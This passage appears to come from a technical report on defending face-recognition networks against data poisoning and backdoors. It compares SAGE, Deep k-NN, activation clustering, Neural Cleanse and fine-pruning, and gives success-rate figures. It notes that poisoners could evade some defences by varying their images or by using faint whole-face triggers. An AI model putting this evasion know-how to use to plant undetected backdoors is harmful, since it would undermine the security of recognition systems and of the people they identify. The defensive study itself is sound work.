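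ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·cos(zᵢ, zⱼ))·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·cos(zᵢ, zⱼ))

The trainer removes the image if the formula gives at least 0.5. The scale τ controls how much the most similar examples count. Suppose τ is 13, one of the values that Han and colleagues report, and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. The formula gives 0.83, so the trainer removes the image. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.6 instead, the formula would give 0.27 and the trainer would keep it.

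All the tests used general images. Han and colleagues first tested SAGE against three attacks without a trigger, each designed to make the network misclassify one chosen test image. In CIFAR-10, where 500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, SAGE found 480 to 500 of them on average. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, 35% to 51% of them clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. In Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, and the success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

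Deep k-NN, a check that relies on labels, did worse. Much like identity clustering, it removes an image if most of its nearest neighbours in feature space have a different label. On average, it found between 19 and 219 of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. This fits the expectation that identity clustering will miss many correctly labelled poisoned photos.

SAGE was less effective against backdoors. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for four attacks that each poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 using correctly labeled images.

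| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 13.1 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 89.2 | 27.2 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 93.8 | 46.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 93.8 | 34.0 |

Activation clustering either worked very well or not at all. SAGE helped every time, but some triggers still succeeded in a third to almost half of cases.

A trainer would need to find the first poisoned examples before using SAGE. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels. If the images were poisoned with a public cloaking program, the trainer could run the program to make examples. A poisoner could also make the poisoned images differ from one another. Han and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not test it.

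The large number of classes in face datasets is another obstacle. When the clean examples were selected at random instead of two per class, the number of clean images removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. Two examples for each person in MS1MV2 would mean checking 170,000 photos. Because all the classes are faces, a selection that covers different ages, poses and skin tones might be enough, but this would need testing.

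### People who are poorly represented

SAGE raised false alarms when its examples were unbalanced, which suggests that cleaning could wrongly remove images most often for people who are rare in the reference data. The experiment used classes of objects, so this is only indirect evidence about faces.

Identity clustering could have a similar effect. An older recognizer trained on few faces from one group may give different members of that group similar embeddings. If it confuses two real people, WebFace42M's rules for similar folders would either delete one person's folder or merge both under one name. The recognizer may also fail to link a person's own photos across age or lighting, leaving fewer of them in the largest cluster.

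A trainer could test whether a cleaning method wrongly discards more photos from some groups than others by running it on photos with verified labels and comparing the share it discards from each group. The overall false-alarm rate would not be enough, because a method that discards 15% of the photos from a group that makes up 5% of the dataset, and 1% of the rest, has an overall rate of only 1.7%.

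### Repairing a network after training

Someone who receives a finished network may have no training photos to clean. Neural Cleanse instead tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network's behaviour. For each name k, it searches for a small pattern that makes the network answer k for clean photos of everyone else:

v_k = argmin_v Σᵢ L( f(P(xᵢ, v)), k ) + λ‖v‖₁

Here P puts the pattern v on photo xᵢ, and the last term penalises the pattern's total size. (Guo and colleagues print this term as the largest single change, but say the method compares patterns by total size.) If most names need a pattern of size 90 to 110 and Omar's needs only 25, a backdoor probably leads to Omar. The defender then adds the pattern to 20% of a set of clean photos, keeps the correct names, and trains the network further on the whole set so that it learns to ignore the pattern.

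Guo and colleagues report that after the repair, triggers worked at most 5.7% of the time on handwritten digits, traffic signs and YouTube Faces, and accuracy on clean images was 92% to 97%. The search took 14.6 seconds per person on YouTube Faces, or 5.2 hours for 1,286 people. At the same speed, it would take two weeks for MS1MV2 and almost a year for the two million people in WebFace42M. A later method was 9.7 times faster on a network that recognizes 2,622 people.

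Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, confined to one place, and effective on everyone's face, as a patch can be. A faint wave pattern over the whole face does not meet these conditions. Fine-pruning works without relying on any particular kind of trigger. It removes the parts of the network that respond least to clean images, because a backdoor often uses them, and then trains the network further on clean data. In tests that included YouTube Faces, attack success rates after fine-pruning were between 0% and 28.8%.

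Neural Cleanse also needs the final layer with its list of names, which a face recognizer normally lacks by the time an operator buys it. The operator could instead search for a pattern that makes different people match each other. But FIBA's mask has this effect on clean networks, so finding such a pattern would not prove that anyone had planted a backdoor.
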